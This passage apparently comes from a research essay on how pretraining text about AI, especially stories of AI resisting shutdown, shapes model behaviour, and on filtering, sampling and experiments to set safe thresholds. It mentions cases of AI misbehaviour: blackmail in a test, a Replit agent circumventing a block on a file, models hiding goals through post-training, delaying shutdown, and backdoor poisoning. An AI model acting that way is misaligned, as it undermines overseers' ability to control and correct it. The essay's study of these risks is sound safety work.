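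The same experiment compared documents that described AI assistants as compassionate with documents that praised compassion without mentioning AI. The documents about AI assistants made the model noticeably more compassionate, so a description seems to have more effect when it names the role the model is later trained to play.

### Reflections throughout pretraining

In the experiments described so far, the added text came shortly before post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested whether a character is harder to remove when the model has been trained on that character's words from the start. The researchers took a corpus of 500 billion tokens and selected about 10% of its documents, half of that text harmful and half harmless. They inserted a short comment at a random point in each document, such as a first-person reflection on why the preceding passage was objectionable. Another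 model wrote the comments to fit a constitution, and a marker before each one identified the speaker as the assistant. The 51 million comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training text.

One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, a second only in the final stage, and a third not at all. All three were then trained on the same 300,000 example conversations, in which the assistant reflected on its values in a similar way. In the main test, the models chose between two actions in a moral dilemma, such as reporting faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug or hiding them to keep the drug available.

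The model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the one trained without them. Adding the comments only at the end brought no improvement. On the harder questions about the constitution, the model trained on them throughout beat the late one by 14 points. In a smaller pair of models, trained on 100 billion tokens, the leads were only about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the harder questions, so small experiments may understate the effect of early text. However, the model that got the comments late was at least as good as the one trained on them throughout at refusing harmful requests designed to get past its training.

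This does not necessarily contradict the forgetting experiments, in which the most recent text had the largest effect. The comments that began early also continued to the end, so the experiment compares "throughout" with "only at the end" and does not test pages that all come early and then stop. The late comments may have done so little partly because the final stage makes progressively smaller adjustments to the weights. The researchers trained each version once and scored the dilemmas by the probability the model gave to each option, not by what it did.

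Whether the character appeared depended on post-training. When the researchers replaced the matching conversations with ordinary answers to the same requests, most of the benefit on the dilemmas did not appear. They call the missing step persona binding, meaning that post-training connects the assistant to a character the model already learned in pretraining. A model could therefore contain a well-developed character that its developer never sees, because the post-training conversations fit a different one.

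Post-training can also leave out part of a character, and what the model learned in pretraining can partly fill that gap. For each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers removed every example conversation that cited the article, trained each model on the rest, and then asked questions that called for that article. The model that had read comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after the full training. The model that had read none never cited it.

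After further training on 60,000 examples about chemistry, all the finished models chose worse on the dilemmas and the constitution questions, but those whose training had included comments throughout kept their lead. Refusals weakened more. On one set of harmful requests, compliance rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples brought it back to about 2% and restored most of the lost values.

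The comments were the assistant's own words, and when the researchers rewrote them in the third person, most of the benefit on the constitution questions disappeared in the smaller model. The three hundred pages describe AI systems from outside, so their effect may be less likely to last, even apart from how few they are. Nobody has tested whether the binding survives reinforcement learning.

### A drop in the ocean

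The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about the future of AI, argued in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (18 July 2025) that developers have little to fear from such text, because post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. The group was responding to critics who said its stories about AI takeover might help to cause one. It cited Claude 4, which acted mostly like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, and not like the Terminator, despite all the science fiction in its training data. The model even seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most internet text does not reflect.

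The group expected the balance to shift further because it forecast that reasoning training would grow from 1–10% of training compute to half by 2026. It admitted that it had no formal argument connecting a stage's share of compute with its share of a model's values. The compute forecast has held up fairly well. In August 2026, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reported that some laboratories already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

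The group cited a 2025 experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence. Training on documents that described Claude as cheating on its tasks made a model cheat more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect. The model had also been trained on these documents late and separately, which made them more salient than the same text scattered through a corpus. OpenAI's later results in chat and agentic tasks also support the group's view. Tice and colleagues' results count against it, because their models still differed after post-training. So does the research cited in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, in which it was harder for post-training to remove behaviour learned in pretraining than the reverse.

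Claude 4 is also a weaker example than it seemed, because Anthropic has since blamed internet text for those models' blackmail, which appeared in a test unlike the ordinary chats of their safety training. David Spies had already suggested, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post, that a model falls back on characters from pretraining when a situation is far enough from anything in post-training.

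Spies gave the example of a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions. Scott Alexander, who helped write the post, answered that flattery comes from post-training, because human raters prefer friendly and approving answers. Spies agreed, but thought the rest of the behavior came from pretraining, since a model rewarded for flattery might also do whatever else flatterers do in stories. Alexander said this made sense. Another reader asked whether a capable model might hide the goals it had learned in pretraining until post-training was over. Alexander replied that the model would already have to be good at pursuing goals by the end of pretraining. He expected it to learn this later, in training that would mostly replace the earlier goals.

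The experiment with the missing articles is good evidence for Spies's view, and so is the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave it another name. Together they suggest that post-training dominates in the situations it covers and that pretraining matters most in others. For example, an assistant's post-training may include thousands of polite conversations but no situation in which it learns that the server it controls will go offline at six. If so, the three hundred pages could affect its behavior more in that situation than in an ordinary chat.

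Training on documents about good behaviour might not be enough. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites research in which training on a constitution before post-training helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist active pressure. Li and colleagues got their best results when they trained on the documents first and then on example conversations that agreed with them. By the same logic, post-training that rewards a model for finishing its task by any means could reinforce what it learned from pages about resisting shutdown.

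The AI Futures Project also argued that any one story is "a drop in the ocean" beside thousands of others about good and bad AIs and millions about people. This is a strong argument about adding one more story to an ordinary corpus, but it is much weaker for a filtered corpus, because the filter also removes the thousands of stories that were supposed to outweigh the one. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were also a tiny share of the training data, and they were enough because no other text concerned the trigger phrase. The AI Futures Project made an exception to its argument, noting one expert's view that text about a specific, named model is more worrying than text about AIs in general. If its argument proved wrong, it wanted companies to remove the harmful stories from the training data.

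### A model that never becomes an assistant

A model built only to prove theorems or predict the shapes of molecules may get no chat training. If its corpus contains the three hundred pages, no later conversations will overwrite their effect, which will fade only as the model trains on other text. It might therefore take fewer pages to have a lasting effect on a narrow model than on an assistant.

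But chat training also teaches a model that it is an AI. When a model simply continues a mathematical statement with a proof, nothing leads it to use what it has read about AI systems. Tice and colleagues told their base models in the prompt that they were AIs. Without such a prompt, what a model learned from the pages might remain in its weights and never affect a proof.

The role could come back in other ways. Software that lets the model run programs may include an instruction beginning "You are an AI agent". Reinforcement learning with tools might teach the model to distinguish its own actions from outside input, as the researchers who found the self-index suspect. Somebody else might later add chat training to turn the theorem prover into a mathematics tutor. That training could erase what the pages taught the model, or it could connect those lessons to the new tutor, as the matching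 conversations did for the character in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. A developer who releases the weights can't control which happens.

OpenAI's three models are the closest published case, because their later training consisted of reasoning tasks without any safety training. They could still hold a conversation and act as agents, and the bad examples did not make them worse on average in the agentic tasks. However, their ordinary pretraining corpus contained a great deal of other text about AI.

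Reasoning training could also produce the behaviour without the corpus. The AI Futures Project describes a programming agent at the company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone, then looked for ways around the block when Replit cut off its access. The group expects training on hard problems to make models pursue success in this way. A theorem prover rewarded only for finished proofs might likewise learn to avoid interruptions. If a developer caught it delaying a shutdown, they would need to train a second model without the three hundred pages before attributing the behaviour to them.

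## How much text about AI could remain without harm

The hypothetical developer knows that three hundred pages got past the filter, but a real developer would have to estimate that number, knowing only how many documents the filter removed.

### From a miss rate to a number of pages

The estimate depends on the filter's miss rate, the fraction of unwanted documents that it lets through:

documents left = documents in the corpus × share about AI × miss rate

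Tice and colleagues pretrained on 500 billion tokens, or 500 million documents if the average document is 1,000 tokens long. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the text. If the same share of documents is about AI, the corpus contains 46.5 million documents about AI.

| Miss rate | Documents about AI left | Of these, self-descriptions, if they make up 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 465,000 | 4,650 |
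| 0.1% | 46,500 | 465 |
| 0.01% | 4,650 | about 47 |
| about 5 in a million | 250 | 2 or 3 |

The figure of 1 in 100 is invented, but most documents about AI are not self-descriptions. A review of speech recognition software or a paper on classifying X-rays gives a model little to apply to itself. If the developer cares only about self-descriptions, missing 0.1% of them might be good enough, but the miss rate for self-descriptions could be much higher than the average for all text about AI.

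The figure of 46.5 million is probably too high. The blocklist also flagged pages about software and biology, and it was more likely to flag long documents, which have more chances to contain a listed term.

A model may also train on a leftover document more than once. Tice and colleagues refilled their filtered corpus with repeated documents, so about a tenth of what their filter missed would have appeared again. Repetition is greater for models trained on scarce text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of old books and records, going through them about 2.6 times. At that rate, 300 leftover pages would have resulted in nearly 800 exposures.

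### How well filters work

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thorough published filters, though it was built to limit what a model learned about biology that could help someone make a weapon, not about AI. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. In one version, the researchers removed everything flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged midtraining documents and cleared nearly half, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

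The models trained on the remaining text did poorly on questions about the unwanted biology, and fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about it did not easily restore the knowledge. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. An imperfect filter can therefore be good enough for its purpose. But a few surviving documents supply only some of the many facts that make up a laboratory technique, whereas any surviving page can contain the whole claim that AI systems resist shutdown, because it fits in one sentence.

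O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their second stage spared harmless documents that the first had flagged, but such a stage can only add misses, because it is not applied to the documents that passed the first. To lower the miss rate, a developer has to run a second filter on those documents. If the filters' errors are independent, two that each miss 1% would together miss 1 in 10,000, and three would miss 1 in a million.

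Attempts to train models only on historical text suggest that filtering mistakes are often related. TypewriterLM's corpus was meant to end in 1913, but the model's answers included some information about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to periodicals that began before 1913. The library catalogue gave the year each series started, so later volumes passed the filter.

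The makers of talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, had a similar problem. They used a classifier to look for anachronistic phrases, yet the model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has a new preface. If one filter missed the preface because the catalogue dated the book to 1925, a second filter that relied on the same date would miss it too. Likewise, several filters that look for AI vocabulary could all miss a novel in which the crew calls the ship's computer "Mother".

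Testing the finished model is another way to look for leftover text, but a weak one. Luo and colleagues asked historical models about events after their cut-off dates, and no model gave a correct account with the right year for more than 0.1% of them. When the year was ignored, the highest rate was 0.9%. However, the version of TypewriterLM that scored 0.1% gave a correct account with the right year for only 6.2% of events before 1913, which its corpus was supposed to cover. A model can fail to mention a fact that is in its training data, so a low score does little to rule out a few hundred leftover pages.

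### What a sample can certify

The developer could instead draw documents at random from the filtered corpus and check them. Suppose a fraction p of the documents are harmful. The chance that n random documents include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance that a random sample of n documents contains no harmful ones falls to 5% when np is about 3, where p is the fraction of all the documents that are harmful. So if the sample contains none, the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

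If 250 of 500 million documents are harmful, that is 1 in 2 million, so the developer would have to sample about 6 million documents and find none harmful to rule out that many. At two minutes each, reading them would take a person 200,000 hours. A language model could read them instead, but it would miss some harmful documents. If it recognised only 90% of them, the sample would have to grow to 6.7 million.

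The sample must also contain no harmful documents, which is unlikely unless the corpus has far fewer of them than the limit allows. If 125 remained, half the permitted number, a sample of 6 million documents would include at least one 78% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the corpus could contain only about 19.

Searching where harmful pages are likely to be reduces the number of documents to check. Suppose that 10 million of the 500 million documents mention a computer, a robot or some other thinking machine. Ruling out 250 harmful pages among those 10 million takes a sample of 120,000 clean documents. The result doesn't cover the other 490 million, so the check and the filter would both miss a story that uses none of the search terms.

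By the same rule, a test on known examples can prove little about a filter. Tice and colleagues used 230 documents to design their blocklist. Even if those had been a fair sample of unwanted text, catching them all would show only that the miss rate was below 1.3%, which could still mean about 600,000 missed documents among 46.5 million. Confirming a miss rate of no more than 5 in a million would require testing the filter on about 600,000 labelled examples and catching every one.

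### Count, share or competition

Even a developer who knew exactly how many harmful descriptions of AI remained in the corpus could not tell from that alone whether they would do harm. The effect could depend on the number of these descriptions, on their share of all documents in the corpus, or on their share of the documents that describe AI.

How well the same filter works depends greatly on which of these three possibilities is true. Suppose a corpus has 40 million factual documents about AI and 400,000 stories and, for simplicity, that all the stories show AI systems resisting control and none of the factual documents do. The factual documents use standard terms such as "machine learning", so the filter misses only 1 in 10,000. The stories use invented names and figures of speech, so it misses 1 in 20. That leaves 4,000 factual documents and 20,000 stories. The filter has removed 99.94%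 of the documents about AI, but stories have gone from 1% to 83% of the documents about AI that the model is trained on.

| Corpus | Stories (N) | Factual documents (M) | N ÷ D | N ÷ (N + M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million documents, unfiltered | 400,000 | 40 million | 0.08% | 1% |
| Even filter, missing 1 in 1,000 of each | 400 | 40,000 | 0.00008% | 1% |
| Uneven filter | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.004% | 83% |
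| Uneven filter, corpus ten times larger | 200,000 | 40,000 | 0.004% | 83% |

The uneven filter makes the corpus twenty times safer if harm depends on the count or share of documents, but much more dangerous if harm depends on competition between the two kinds. In the latter case, the filter that treats both kinds alike has no effect. A tenfold larger corpus is more dangerous only if harm depends on the count.

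None of these rules fits all the evidence. In Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the number of planted documents decided the outcome, but no other documents competed with them. Tice and colleagues' filtered model chose the harmful answer less often than their unfiltered one. If only the proportion of good to bad descriptions mattered, and their blocklist had removed the same share of each, the two models would have behaved alike. The blocklist may have removed a larger share of the descriptions of hostile AIs, since part of it was written to catch them, or the number of descriptions may matter as well as their proportion.

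A combined rule is more plausible than any of the three. A model that reads nothing about AI still has expectations from text about people and ordinary machines, and a few pages have to outweigh those. Let K be the number of documents about AI that would have as much influence as these expectations. Then

effect ∝ N ÷ (N + M + K)

When N is much larger than both M and K, the harmful pages dominate. When K is much larger than N and M, the effect is roughly N ÷ K, so it depends on the number of harmful pages. When M is the largest, the effect depends mainly on competition from other pages.

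Suppose K is 10,000, a figure invented for illustration. The result is 1% for the unfiltered corpus and 59% after the uneven filter. A filter a hundred times stricter on both kinds of text would lower it to 2%, and one a thousand times stricter would lower it to 0.2%. So a fairly strict filter could be worse than none, and in this example it would have to be more than a hundred times stricter to help. This depends on the filter being uneven, which a developer can check by measuring the miss rate separately for research papers, news, fiction and conversations.

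Restoring the balance, with the stories back at 1%, would require putting back nearly 2 million factual documents. For a developer who wanted a model with little knowledge of AI, that would reverse much of the removal.

### Models that have read almost nothing about AI

A few models show what happens when a corpus contains very little text in which an AI speaks. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied Pythia-410M, a small base model trained on The Pile, a corpus of 383 billion tokens that dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in it. At 34 points in training, Šekrst had the model continue passages about consciousness and inner life, for example as the answer to a question or as part of a story.

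A speaker called itself an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst read all 62 and judged them to be accidents. Usually the model answered as a person, such as someone being interviewed by a reporter. Yet by her counts, the words "I am an AI" appear almost a hundred times in The Pile. Those statements had no visible effect on how the model described itself. However, the model was small, and unlike Tice and colleagues' prompts, none of the prompts set it up as an AI assistant.

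Her second model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, read 4 trillion tokens that included some chatbot transcripts. At the end of pretraining, a speaker called itself an AI in 1.8% of the model's continuations. Across pretraining, about three-quarters of such statements came in response to a story about a chatbot. The model could write an AI character but seldom spoke as an AI otherwise. After the developers fine-tuned it on 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations, the share of continuations in which a speaker called itself an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1%.

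Šekrst's figures imply that "as an AI language model" appears about 730 times in a corpus close to the one OLMo 2 was pretrained on, and about 1,700 times in the fine-tuning conversations. The count was little more than twice as high in fine-tuning, but the phrase's share of the text was nearly ten thousand times higher and the effect was far larger, which a rule based only on the count would not predict.

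The conversations differed from the pretraining text in three ways besides share. They came last, they put the phrase in the assistant's own turn, and they contained thousands of similar statements such as "as an AI, I", which is rare in the pretraining text. Šekrst emphasises the second difference, arguing that the conversations make the model itself the speaker, whereas pretraining text only depicts machines that speak. When she gave the fine-tuned model the same prompts without the markers that show whose turn it is, the rate fell from 31.1% to 7.1%. A theorem prover that never sees those markers may therefore be unlikely to treat leftover pages about AI as describing itself.

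Historical models are a more extreme case, because their corpora should contain nothing about modern AI. The evidence of how they describe themselves is anecdotal. In *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, the model replied that it was a man born in Virginia in 1856 who had studied law but never practised, though the question invited a human answer. A reader who tried the model after seeing *What am I if not an AI* reported that it called itself a lawyer or a physician. If these answers are typical, a model without the concept of an AI assistant describes itself as the kind of person who wrote the books it was trained on.

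Talkie gave these answers although modern AI had helped to train it. Levine and colleagues built their first example conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then had Claude grade talkie's answers, and fine-tuned talkie on its conversations with Claude. They acknowledge that this shaped talkie's behaviour, and an earlier version answered in the style of an internet list after the grading stage. A developer who removes all text about AI from the corpus can still bring back an assistant's habits by using a commercial assistant to grade the model.

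TypewriterLM needed only about 1,000 examples to start following instructions, though it went through them 15 times. Luo and colleagues took the wording of every answer from texts written before 1913, so the examples taught the model to respond to requests without teaching it that it was a machine. A useful experiment would train this model or talkie on ten, a hundred and then a thousand statements that it is an AI, and record when it starts to describe itself as one. Unlike an ordinary model, either would have almost no text about AI in its earlier training data to confuse the result.

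The closest experiment, described in *What am I if not an AI*, ran in the opposite direction. It used reinforcement learning on about 200 prompts about identity to train two ordinary assistants, with the highest reward for coherent, engaging answers in which the model did not call itself an AI. One model came to describe itself as Maria, a Catholic who was usually an immigrant to the United States or the child of immigrants. The other often claimed to be a park ranger called Emily. Both also began giving direct political opinions, which they had previously avoided. But when asked what kind of artificial being it was, the second model said it was an android. A small set of prompts changed how the models described themselves without erasing their knowledge of machines. Reinforcement learning can sample many answers to each prompt, so 200 prompts are not equivalent to 200 documents.

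A clean training corpus also doesn't protect a model from descriptions it encounters later. Talkie's training text contained nothing about digital computers, yet it could write very simple Python programs when its prompt included examples. O'Brien and colleagues' models could use dangerous biological information when the prompt supplied it. An assistant trained on a clean corpus but given web access could find the three hundred pages there, and would have little other knowledge of AI to weigh them against.

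### An experiment to find the threshold

To measure a threshold, researchers would start with a corpus filtered as strictly as possible and add descriptions in known amounts. The descriptions should all make one claim, such as that AI systems resist shutdown, in many different wordings. One possible design is:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Descriptions added | 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 |
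| Size of the corpus | 8, 25 and 80 billion tokens |
| Kind of description | Factual account, story, or first-person statement by an assistant |
| Repeats | 5 runs of each, with different random seeds |

A random seed is the number that sets the order of the data and the model's starting weights, so runs with different seeds show how much results vary by chance. All three kinds can share the runs with no added descriptions, which makes 330 runs.

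The steps are chosen so that the three rules predict different results. If the effect depends on the number of descriptions, 300 will have about the same effect in every corpus. If it depends on their share of the corpus, 100 in the smallest corpus will have about the same effect as 300 in the middle one and 1,000 in the largest. To test competition, the researchers could keep 1,000 harmful descriptions in one corpus and vary the number of added ordinary accounts of AI from 0 to 100,000.

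Experiments on how much text about AI could remain without harm would need a control, because a model trained on stories of defiance might become more defiant whoever the stories are about. Replacing the AI in each document with a human clerk would show how much of the effect depends on the documents being about AI.

After training, the researchers would test all three levels of adoption. For recall, they would ask the model how AI systems respond to shutdown. For self-attribution, they would ask whether it would resist shutdown itself. For behaviour, they would put the model in charge of a simulated server, announce a shutdown, and count how often it interferes. They should run these tests before and after the same post-training, since the threshold could differ at each point.

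Whether this is affordable depends on the size of the models. One of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used to train AI. At that scale, 330 runs would take 6.6 million hours, or about $11.5 million at the $35,000 they paid per run. The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. With 400 million parameters, a run would therefore take about 17 hours on the smallest corpus and 170 on the largest. All 330 runs would take about 26,000 hours, about 30% more than a single run of the larger model.

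Experiments on small models have to come first. They can show which of the three rules holds, but they can't settle the question, because a small model could answer questions about shutdown but could hardly manage a server, and the smallest GPT-3 models seldom acted on descriptions that larger ones acted on. A few larger runs, with numbers of documents chosen from those results, would then have to test behaviour.

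### How to show that a number is harmless

Finding no significant difference between 300 descriptions and none would not prove that 300 are safe, because a small or noisy experiment usually finds no significant difference. The researchers need an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the claim of no effect. Before training, they choose a harm margin, the largest increase in bad behaviour that they would accept. Since only an increase matters here, they can use a one-sided version and call a number of descriptions harmless only if

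measured increase + 1.645 × standard error < harm margin

The left-hand side is the largest increase still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the rate of interference varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points. With five runs at each number of descriptions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. Even if the measured increase were zero, the results would be compatible with an increase of up to about 2 points, so the test would fail. An 80% chance of passing when there is no effect would require about 50 runs with the descriptions and 50 without. Those 100 runs would take 1,700 hours for the small model on the smallest corpus and 2 million for one like Tice and colleagues'. The 330 runs could therefore show where an effect begins, but showing that a particular number of descriptions is safe would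 require a second round, with many seeds at just one or two numbers.

Detecting rare lapses takes many trials as well as many runs. By the rule of three, researchers must see a model receive 3,000 shutdown notices without interfering before they can say, with 95% confidence, that it interferes less than once in a thousand times.

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about consequences. One extra refusal in a hundred might be tolerable in a chatbot that an operator can close at any time, but far too many in an agent that runs a company's servers. A corpus that is acceptable for training the chatbot could therefore be unacceptable for training the agent.

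### The cost of each policy

Without a measured threshold, a developer can try to remove all text about AI, accept a limit that somebody has tested, or add descriptions of well-behaved AI to outweigh the bad ones.

A developer who aims for zero doesn't need to know which rule is correct. Filtering takes little compute, judging by O'Brien and colleagues' filter, and the loss of general ability is small. The last few hundred documents are the hardest to eliminate. No sample can show that none remain, so the developer would have to check the entire corpus with a method that never misses. Extending the blocklist also removes more harmless text, and if it catches more factual writing than fiction, the remaining text about AI becomes more one-sided.

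For a narrow model, it may be easier to choose sources than to filter them. A theorem prover could learn from formal proofs and mathematics textbooks, which are unlikely to mention AI. Historical text is a more extreme choice, and using it can weaken a model. Levine and colleagues found that scanned text transcribed by conventional software was only 30% as useful for training as text transcribed by people, or about 70% after simple cleaning. Talkie, which was trained on historical text, also did worse overall than an otherwise identical model trained on modern web text, even on tests that left out questions about things unknown in 1930. An early cut-off also doesn't exclude every relevant story. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and the source of the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and kill nearly everyone.

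No tested limit exists yet, but one would be easier to verify. Ruling out 250 harmful documents in 500 million takes 6 million clean samples, while ruling out 2,500 takes 600,000 and ruling out 25,000 takes 60,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of documents shown to be harmless therefore cuts the samples needed by a factor of ten, which could help make up for the work of running the experiment. The limit would apply only to models, descriptions and later training similar to those tested. A developer would want a wide safety margin, such as allowing 100 documents if 1,000 had no effect, and would have to repeat at least part of the test for a much larger model.

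Adding good descriptions is the only one of the three policies with a large measured effect on how models choose, and it doesn't require the developer to find every bad page. It suits a general assistant because such a model will learn about AI anyway. It reduces general ability slightly more than filtering does, and the developer has to generate the documents and guess which situations they should cover. The policy works by raising M if competition matters, but if only the count matters, it will do little against the remaining bad pages, although the new text may still improve behaviour for other reasons.

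Adding good examples of AI could backfire for a theorem prover, because they would put back the knowledge of AI that the filter was meant to keep out. If the examples were written in an assistant's voice, the prover might also begin to apply the three hundred pages about AI to itself. OLMo 2 rarely wrote as an AI until it was trained on conversations in which an AI was the speaker.
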